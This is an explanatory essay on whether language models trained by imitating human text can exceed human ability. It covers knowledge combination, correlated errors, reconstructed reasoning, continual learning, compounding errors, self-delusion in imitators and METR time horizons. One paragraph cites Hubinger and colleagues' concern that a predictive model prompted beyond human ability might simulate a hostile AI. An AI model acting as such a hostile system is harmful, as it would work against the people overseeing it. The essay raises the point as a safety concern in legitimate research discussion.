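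In one experiment, each expert knew the facts in one subject area. A language model with a billion parameters was trained on those facts and on 80,000 combined facts that each fell within a single expert's knowledge. On combinations that needed two experts, it answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from which names tend to appear together. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, such as the name of a town, raised it to over 60%.

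The model had learned nearly all of the single facts, so most of its failures came from not combining them. Writing out the intermediate step helps because it turns one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, each of which some expert could answer. Chain of thought therefore accounts for much of the performance here, and a model can learn it by imitation. But the wording of these questions shows which two facts to combine, while in research, finding which facts belong together is often the hard part.

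Tacit knowledge is one of two mechanisms that Cunningham adds to the three in the taxonomy. People can often recognise a good summary or picture without being able to produce one, so a model that learns to predict their judgments can be used to search for something they would rate above their own work. If this search changes the weights, it is a form of training on reward and falls outside the strict claim.

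A model can also outperform the people it imitates by having a better prior, meaning that its built-in assumptions suit the subject better than theirs do. A model trained on astronomical records might find a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. However, the orbit experiments with small transformers showed that a network can predict planetary motion very well without learning a law that it can apply elsewhere.

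Cunningham notes that the wording of the prompt would matter in such a case. If the model is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer of the time would, mistakes included. If it is given the opening "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict the observation itself, which depends on where Venus really is. A model may therefore have knowledge that its sources lacked but not show it when asked a plain question, because the people it imitates would not have known the answer.

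### How far past human ability

None of the experiments shows a model discovering a skill that its sources lacked. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues say that denoising gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Their chess models made fewer blunders but did not invent a new kind of play, whereas programs trained by playing against themselves have.

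Cunningham distinguishes two senses in which a model can be superhuman. In the weaker sense, its average error is smaller than that of the best single person. In the much stronger sense, it beats whoever is best on each particular question. Denoising and selection can easily achieve the first, but Cunningham thinks the second requires combining knowledge, better priors or tacit knowledge. As of 2023, he had found no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could.

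Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, are more sceptical of imitation and see "no reason to believe" that a model trained purely to imitate people would generalise beyond their ability. This is too strong as stated, since the chess models outperformed the players they imitated. It is more plausible for skills that nobody in the data has, because a vote can't recover correct answers that nobody gave.

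They expect more from a predictor, which they describe as a model of the world that works out what would probably be observed in a given situation. Developers could give it the opening of a paper by an unusually able researcher, or give it a record of a project's start and ask for the results a year later. A good predictor might then write something better than any text it had seen, because it has inferred what abler people would write. The same next-token training can produce either kind of system. They differ in how the network generalises, and a developer can't tell from the training loss alone which kind they have.

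Suppose a model is trained on chess games that list the players' ratings, none of them above 1500, and is then prompted to continue a game between players rated 2500. An imitator in Hubinger's sense would have no basis for playing above 1500. A predictor might have learned how play changes between 1000 and 1500 and extend the trend, for instance by looking further ahead. But the network would still have to be able to find the stronger moves, because the prompt only specifies the level of play.

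Hubinger and colleagues also put an upper limit on this method, which they call "max human", the most that any conceivable person or group could produce. If a prompt requires something beyond that, a good predictor should predict what an AI would write, since no human could have written the text. They regard this as dangerous because the predicted AI might be hostile. The limit is still far above the ability of any actual writer, and it leaves room for general cognitive capability.

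### The imitation plateau

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has described an "imitation plateau", a future in which imitation takes AI close to human level and then stalls. AI systems in this future do a large share of human work even though they lack some ingredient of general intelligence that people have. Kosoy argues that imitation could get this far because a human mind may be much easier to learn than the world. With enough computing power, a network could represent a mind accurately, but not the whole world that the mind has to deal with. By copying the mind, the network would acquire ways of reasoning that it could not have learned directly.

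Kosoy expected some superhuman performance even on the plateau. Developers could run the imitators at faster than human speed, remove some of the noise in their behaviour, and simulate a person on a good day. Further progress would require someone to find the missing ingredient, perhaps with the imitators' help.

One objection was that the plateau would not last. Human-level imitators could write out their reasoning in full, which people rarely do, and developers could train better models on it. Training also takes far more computing power than running a finished model, so a developer able to train one imitator could probably run many at high speed. Kosoy agreed that the plateau might be short, but thought research could be among the last things to be automated, because there are few able researchers to imitate and learning to think coherently for longer might take much more data.

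Developers now add reinforcement learning to imitation without waiting to learn whether imitation alone would stall, so that question remains open. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* notes that the resulting systems already outperform human mathematicians in some ways. It is also unknown how much a large number of human-level imitators could do.

Many copies of one model are not like many people, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

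p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent voters (ρ = 0), the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a majority becomes reliable if p is above one half. With any positive correlation, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. If ρ is 0.2, 100 copies have the same variance as about five independent voters, and using a million copies barely reduces it further.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing models for their diversity reduces the problem somewhat.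 *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, though on one broad set of exam questions the difference was only about 0.9 in every 100.

Besides voting, copies could divide up work, such as running different experiments or checking different steps of a proof. Shared weaknesses would matter less there because nobody would be relying on the copies' agreement. They could also all try the same problem if its answer can be checked reliably. If each has a 1% chance of solving it and their failures are independent, 100 copies have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1%. Large numbers of human-level imitators could therefore greatly speed up research where people can divide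 the work or check the results, but may do little for a problem that needs an idea none of the copies is likely to have.

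## What written records leave out

People often reach a new idea through work they never write down. A mathematician may try a dozen approaches to a problem over several months, abandon eleven, and publish four pages that go straight from the assumptions to the result. A model trained on those pages gets no record of why the mathematician chose that approach or why the others failed.

Behaviour cloning assumes that the imitator has the same information as the expert. A model that imitates text has only part of it, because the author wrote each line with months of work in mind and the model has only the preceding text. Notebooks, drafts and online discussions record some false starts, but people publish far more finished work than notes.

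### Reconstructing the missing thoughts

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to restore some of this thinking. They treat a passage X as the result of unwritten thoughts Z, so that p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z). A language model writes a plausible Z for every few sentences of a document, filling in the background knowledge and reasoning steps that the author took for granted. A second model then trains on the thoughts and the document together, by ordinary next-token prediction. In some training examples the thoughts come before the passage, which teaches the model to generate thoughts before text, and in others they come after, which teaches it to infer thoughts from text.

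The second model had 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. The researchers gave it 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared it with copies that were also trained for 8 billion tokens, but on different text. MATH is a set of competition problems, which are harder than the school problems in GSM8K.

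| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

On MATH, the reconstructed thoughts were worth more than nearly 17 times as much human text. Some of the gain may have come from copying GPT-4o-mini, which was the stronger model, so Ruan and colleagues also had a model write its own thoughts. It first trained on 240 million tokens with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. It then proposed four sets of thoughts for each passage in a larger collection, and a program picked one at random, with weights

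w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

where q(Z | X) is the probability with which the model proposed that set. If one set makes the passage four times as likely as another does, it gets four times the weight, other things being equal. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the result, used that copy to write better thoughts, and repeated the process. MATH scores rose for three rounds, and the model beat others that had spent the same computing power on the plain text.

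Nobody checked the thoughts for correctness in these rounds. They only had to be simple and help predict what a person had written, so imitation can apparently recover some of the reasoning people leave out. But a finished proof shows almost nothing of the approaches its author abandoned, and this method does little to train a model to reconstruct them. The experiments also used one small model and mostly mathematical text.

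### Learning that changes the learner

Steven Byrnes, who credits imitation with most of what language models can do, argued in 2026 that they can't learn to do what he calls "real" continual learning by imitation, even from a complete record. After 20 years in a field, a person has different connections in their brain and can use ideas that once made no sense to them to learn new ones. This kind of learning can start from almost nothing and keep building on itself, as AlphaZero's did over a million games of Go against itself. Byrnes doesn't think any set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without those years of change.

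Byrnes asks what would happen if a transformer imitated such a learner. His example is a deep Q-network, an RL system from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by adjusting its weights as it played. Suppose we record its moves over a million steps, from random play to skilled play, and train a transformer to predict each move from the earlier ones. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes expects it to copy the kind of play it has seen, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves.

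The Q-network improves by changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a sequence. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it, but training a transformer only searches among the computations that fit into its layers. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks, a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying an existing branch of mathematics, but not the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has written about.

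Laskin and colleagues (2022) had already reported success with something similar, training transformers on records of RL systems learning. Byrnes is unconvinced, because a transformer that quickly gets good at a game may just be using strategies it saw in the records. He suggests cutting off the records before the RL system has mastered the game and checking whether the transformer beats the RL system's best score. He found no such result in the three papers of this kind that he had read.

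His argument also relies on how transformers pass information along. Each layer can use what the layer below it has computed for the current token and for earlier ones. What layer 7 computes can reach layer 4 at a later token only through the tokens that the model writes. If a text introduces ten new ideas and each depends on the one before, the model needs at least ten successive steps to build them all, and it has a fixed number of layers for those steps.

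Some critics objected that this is a limit of transformers and has little to do with imitation. A transformer with frozen weights has the same number of layers whether it learned from human text or from reward. Byrnes accepts this, and believes RL can't teach a frozen model to learn in the full sense either. If he is right, the foundation claim is also doubtful for work that requires a lot of new learning, unless the weights keep changing during the work. He does not conclude that language models are unintelligent or could never lead to superintelligence.

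### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes illustrates the limit with a model whose developers have removed all linear algebra and everything that builds on it from the training data. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly.

Linear algebra studies matrices, grids of numbers that transform lists of numbers called vectors. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3). The result is the original vector multiplied by 3, which makes (1, 1) an eigenvector of the matrix. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student can get through the book because each chapter changes her brain before she starts the next. The model has to interpret the whole book again for every token it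 writes, in a single pass through its layers. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, and that adding the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject would not help.

The model could calculate (3, 3) by following the textbook's recipe, since that takes only arithmetic. Byrnes grants that a language model with enough room to write could carry out any procedure this way without understanding it, but his argument is about what would work in practice when the task is to build on the subject.

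One critic replied that a model can get around the limit by writing notes to itself. It can put a result from its late layers into words, which its early layers can then process. Over 1,000 tokens, a model with 100 layers could perform up to 100,000 steps in sequence. It could describe a new concept, such as a matrix, in terms it has already learned, and its early layers could use that description to form a representation of the concept for later use. The stored activations would then work much like updated weights.

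Byrnes answers that notes would help no more than additional textbooks. The books already explain what a matrix is, and if the model can't understand them in one pass, it won't understand its own notes either. Each token also carries at most about 18 bits of information, however much the late layers worked out. But Byrnes's answer works only if no text could make the new concepts usable in one pass. That is plausible for a whole field of mathematics but less so for two or three new concepts, and notes might divide a problem into steps that each need only two or three.

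The same critic agreed that today's models are bad at this, and wasn't sure that pretraining would ever make them good at it. Reinforcement learning might, by rewarding a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, for trying several when one fails, and for noticing when it hasn't understood. Longer tasks would put more pressure on the model to learn as it goes. This would be an inefficient way to learn, but the critic pointed out that people also took a long time to develop linear algebra. The reply is a defense of the foundation claim, but it requires giving up the strict claim for tasks of this sort.

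Critics also doubted that a model would have to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to do valuable research. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and many useful results may need only a small addition to them. Byrnes partly agrees. He says that someone who had read two billion lines of code wouldn't need to learn anything new to do many programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. They could just recombine what they already knew. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that although a mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently than a language model, language models still seem to have reached new insights.

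One such result, from May 2026, overturned an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls it real conceptual progress. The AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. This supports the critics, since a few new abstractions may be enough for an important result and a model can evidently handle that many. Byrnes's argument, however, is about the thousands that accumulate over a century of science.

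**Updating the weights.** Finally, developers could have a model solve problems with the help of notes and then train it on its best solutions, so that the new concepts end up in its weights. Byrnes considers this a different subject, because the learning would come from a program that collects data and updates the weights rather than from imitating a learner. He also doubts that such a loop could invent useful concepts without human help. A new field has no textbooks to train on, so the model would need another way to tell good ideas from bad ones. When a commenter mentioned a recent system that had made progress in mathematics in a similar way, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on the proof checker Lean, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

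The line Sutton draws between imitation and continual learning is not very sharp. In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues kept training a single model on four new batches of text in turn, adding thoughts written by the latest version of the model to each batch. It improved faster than models that kept training on thoughts from an earlier version. The weights changed throughout and the method was still next-token prediction, so imitation can be part of continual learning. However, people had written the original text in every batch, whereas Sutton wants the new data to come from the system's own actions.

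### Models trained only on old text

Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the linear algebra experiment, but several groups have done something close to it by training models only on text from before a certain date. They can then ask the models for ideas that people had later. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with no knowledge of anything after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Simply telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

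*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. To test whether models trained on such text could learn to program, its developers put a few Python examples in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. They report that every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

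This is roughly what Byrnes would predict for concepts that appear only in the prompt. However, larger models slowly improved at the test, and a handful of examples helps much less than a textbook. The models were also weak for reasons unrelated to his argument. Old books exist only on paper, and scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary scans performed only 30% as well as models trained with the same computing power on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

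Old text is also much scarcer than modern text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on them. It correctly answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, answered 51%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters answered 77%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. A failure by such a model would be weak evidence about the far stronger systems of 2026.

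A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge gets into the training data through wrong dates, library stamps and modern introductions to old books. Despite its developers' filtering, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If a model like this produced a later discovery, that discovery might have been in its training data.

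Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt at Hassabis's test so far by training a model on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla described to the model the experiments that led to quantum mechanics and relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets of energy. Most of its answers were failures, and it often imitated the language of old physics without connecting the ideas. Imitation also can't fully explain the occasional good answer. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the documentation for one version of the model, describes RL on exactly these conflicts between experiments and older physics.

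Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that failures of this kind are to be expected. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he distinguishes between deducing results from axioms and making the leap to the axioms themselves. He thinks a language model could manage the deduction if it started from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had very little data that pointed to general relativity, so he can't have arrived at it by finding a pattern in many observations. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally unable to make such a leap. The history shows that spotting patterns in measurements isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a model trained on physicists' reasoning couldn't learn how they come up with new assumptions. The experiments with old text are too weak to decide between these views.

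### Methods of continual learning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Developers can still give the model new information by putting documents in its prompt, letting it search a database, or having it keep notes between conversations. If they train it further instead, they risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can reduce forgetting by freezing the original weights and training a small number of extra ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

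Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites other work in which larger and pretrained models forget less, and argues that the usual sequence of training stages would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. The essay describes cumulative learning as the greater weakness. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result, but language models don't yet do this reliably.

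Google has tried changing the network itself. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its weights when it gets surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In its Nested Learning design, some layers change quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks human-level learning would also require a system to gather its own training data and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

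*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to learn three unrelated tasks in a row: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. Rewriting only the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. The best method was self-distillation, which trains the weights on new material while keeping the model's predictions close to those of its previous version. All three scores ended at or above where they had started.

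The same caution was a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers taught the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia from one month to the next, and also tested it on unchanged facts. With self-distillation, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. RL was the best of the methods that train all the weights, since it learned some of the new facts without losing old ones. But RL did badly at predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise, because luck affects share prices so much that the reward often reinforced a wrong answer.

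These tests mostly involve facts and skills that people already had, so they don't test Byrnes's prediction about new fields. Their results on the choice between notes and weights are mixed. In another test, a model carried out chains of tasks in an email program, each depending on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. Notes from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. The 8-billion-parameter model never completed a three-step chain until the researchers trained its weights on a stronger model's successful attempts, after which it completed 40%. The trained model completed only 7% of ten-step chains.

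## Whether a system must learn from its own actions

The email model succeeded on 40% of three-step chains and 7% of ten-step chains, which is close to what independent errors at each step would produce. A 40% success rate over three steps implies about 74% per step, and at that rate all ten steps would succeed about 5% of the time.

Some researchers conclude that a system can't learn to do long tasks from recordings of people's behaviour, and must instead act and learn from the results. The mathematical argument for this view concerns what happens after an imitator's first mistake. Rich Sutton argues, more philosophically, that a system that only copies people has no standard for telling good actions from bad ones.

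### How errors compound

Recordings of a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane do not show how to steer back from the verge. If a car trained on those recordings drifts towards the verge, it encounters a view of the road that was not in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further off the road.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell on how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each scored from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome), and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters.

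Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert. Adding up the chances of a mistake at each step shows that the learner has at most a Tε chance of having gone wrong by any given point. In the worst case it never recovers, and pays the full cost of 1 at every later step. Its expected extra cost at each step is therefore at most Tε, and over all T steps

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

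where J is the expected total cost.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only one step, it would be Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the maximum extra cost from 10 to 40, but raises Tε only from 0.1 to 0.2.

Some tasks do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the average number of mistakes made by a predictor that reads its own previous output. The formula fits, for example, a model that must copy a "yes" or "no" from one step to the next, where a copying error persists until another reverses it. For the same T and ε, it gives an average of 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 for a model that sees the correct previous answer at every step.

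Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". An expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The researchers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the learner on all of it, and repeat. In the driving example, when the car drifts towards the verge, the driver shows how to steer back.

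The extra cost is now at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from comparing runs in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert does the rest. Giving the learner one more step can raise the cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u. Going from all expert to all learner takes T such changes, each adding at most uε on average.

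If the expert can undo any mistake within a step or so, u is about 1 and the extra cost in the example is about 0.1. If one wrong action can ruin everything, as at the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound goes back to 10. In the second bound, ε is instead the error rate in situations that the learner itself gets into, which may be harder to keep at 0.001.

Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods on a kart-racing game, with a human as the expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. DAgger uses no reward, so it is still imitation learning, and a system trained this way could count in favour of the strict claim. But it needs an expert who responds to the learner's own behaviour, which a fixed collection of human text can't provide. For a language model, DAgger would mean asking writers how they would continue passages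 the model had written, including passages with mistakes.

### The same argument for text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a similar argument about language models. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer outside the set of good answers, and the model can never return to it. A 100-token answer then remains good with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.00004.

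This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that they occur at a constant rate and that the model never recovers from one. The last assumption matters most. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong has a 20% chance of recovering at each later token. Its chance of being on track at the end of an answer then levels off at about 95% (0.20 divided by 0.21), however long the answer is.

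People write down some of their corrections, so a model can learn something about recovering from mistakes by imitating them. But published work leaves out most false starts, so the data contains far fewer examples of recovery than a model that makes many mistakes would need.

### When length stops mattering

The T² bound assumes a given error rate for the learner. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how much data a learner needs, and proved that under certain conditions the amount does not depend on the length of the task.

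The argument starts from the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once during a whole run. If this chance is 10% and the task gives a single score of at most R, the learner loses at most a tenth of R on average, however many steps remain after it departs.

The chance of departing need not grow with length either. The log loss summed over a demonstration is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole demonstration. A model that would depart from the expert in 10% of runs assigns the expert's complete run a probability of about 0.9, so it pays a penalty of about 0.1 per demonstration, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. Training can therefore rule out such a model with the same number of demonstrations in either case. If the learner chooses among N possible policies (rules for acting) using n demonstrations, then with probability at least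 1 − δ

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where J now stands for the expected score. The number of steps does not appear. With a million policies, a maximum score of 1 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations are enough to bring the learner within 0.01 of the expert.

One condition is that the learner uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do. With a separate policy for each step, longer tasks would need more data, and consulting the expert during training could help. Another condition is that the total score is limited. If every step adds to the score, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, which is still better than growing in proportion to T².

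The formula above also assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, which human writers don't do. With an expert who varies, halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The number needed still doesn't depend on the task's length if the whole task gets one score with a fixed limit, but if every step adds to the score, it can again grow with the square of the length.

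Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. As they made the tasks longer, the gap between the imitator and the expert stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. Length also had little effect with small language models, though those results were less clear-cut.

Compounding errors are therefore not inevitable in imitation learning. Both this result and the guarantee that Rohatgi and colleagues restate assume that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which is their most doubtful condition. If it can't, errors can again compound as badly as in the older worst case.

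### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

These guarantees also assume that the expert acts on information the learner can see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong when the learner can't see it. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert's choices and their results, but not told what the expert knew, correctly learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize.

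If the model now has to choose, it correctly picks a box at random. But after picking box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in its data held one, even though the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model predicts as if its guess had been made by someone who knew where the prize was.

The mistake gets worse when the model acts repeatedly. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The recorded expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert but doesn't know which machine is best starts by giving each a 20% chance of being best.

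Suppose the model happens to play machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower its estimate of the probability that machine 3 is the best to about 8%. But the model also counts its own choice as evidence, because an expert would have been six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Its estimate rises to 33%. In one of the simulations by Ortega and colleagues, the model played the same poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times.

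The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. In causal notation, the model should use P(θ | do(a)) instead of P(θ | a), where θ is the hidden fact and a is the action. An action chosen without access to θ is no evidence about θ, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), and the model learns about θ only from the action's results. With this change, the simulated players tried several machines and mostly settled on the best one.

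More data or a larger network would not remove the delusion, because the expert acted on knowledge that the recordings leave out. A model can learn to avoid it if an expert gives the right action after each of the model's own choices, much as in DAgger. Ortega and colleagues called doing this from recordings alone an open problem, and thought it would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

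In text, the hidden fact could be something the author had looked up. A model that invents a date in its first sentence may continue as though it had checked the date, because authors who state a date have usually checked it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says it is cheeseburgers again.

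If a perfect model wrote a whole text by itself, the text would still be typical of human writing, even if the model had this delusion. The delusion causes harm when the world or another person responds to the model's actions, as happens in most useful work. Ortega and colleagues also point out that the effect is negligible when the model's observations contain enough information about the hidden fact, as when an assistant has the menu in its prompt and doesn't need to guess.

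### Evidence from long tasks

If errors in generated text were as damaging as LeCun's calculation suggests, language models should fail at nearly all long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length means the time a person would take, and models usually finish several times faster.

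The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

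The exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because there were few very long tasks and METR often had to estimate how long people would take on them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

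Even the low end of that range is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of a fatal error per token. A model that completes a 100,000-token task half the time must average fewer than one fatal error per 100,000 tokens. Either the models make very few serious errors or they recover from most of them.

Errors could still build up at a much lower constant rate. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then have a 1.7% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. But METR's detailed results don't fit this well. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would turn out the same way all six times. Whether GPT-5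 succeeded therefore depended much more on the task than on accumulated bad luck.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take people two minutes. If a system failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, and succeeded at 90% of two-minute tasks, it would succeed at only 21% of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Length may matter more there, or longer tasks may require harder ideas.

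All these recent models were trained with RL as well as imitation. During RL, a model continues from its own earlier text, including any mistakes, and the reward favours attempts in which it recovers from them. Ross and Bagnell argue that an imitator lacks this experience. The METR figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that generating text token by token must fail on long outputs, but weak evidence about how well imitation alone would have worked. A comparable series for base models would be more informative.

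The tasks in the original METR suite also have answers that a program can check, so they suit RL well. The new update includes tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models seem to lag where feedback on their own attempts is hardest to provide, as one would expect if such feedback matters, but these tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

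### Sutton's argument

Sutton's objection would apply even to an imitator that copied perfectly. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that language models lack a goal, and he considers having one the essence of intelligence. He adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggests that next-token prediction is a goal, Sutton replies that it isn't a goal about the world, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

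He argues that without a goal, there is also no ground truth about what to do. In RL, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so a system can check its beliefs about actions by trying them. A language model's training data only shows what somebody did. For example, an 18th-century medical text might recommend bleeding a patient with a fever. A model lowers its loss by predicting that recommendation, whether or not bleeding helps.

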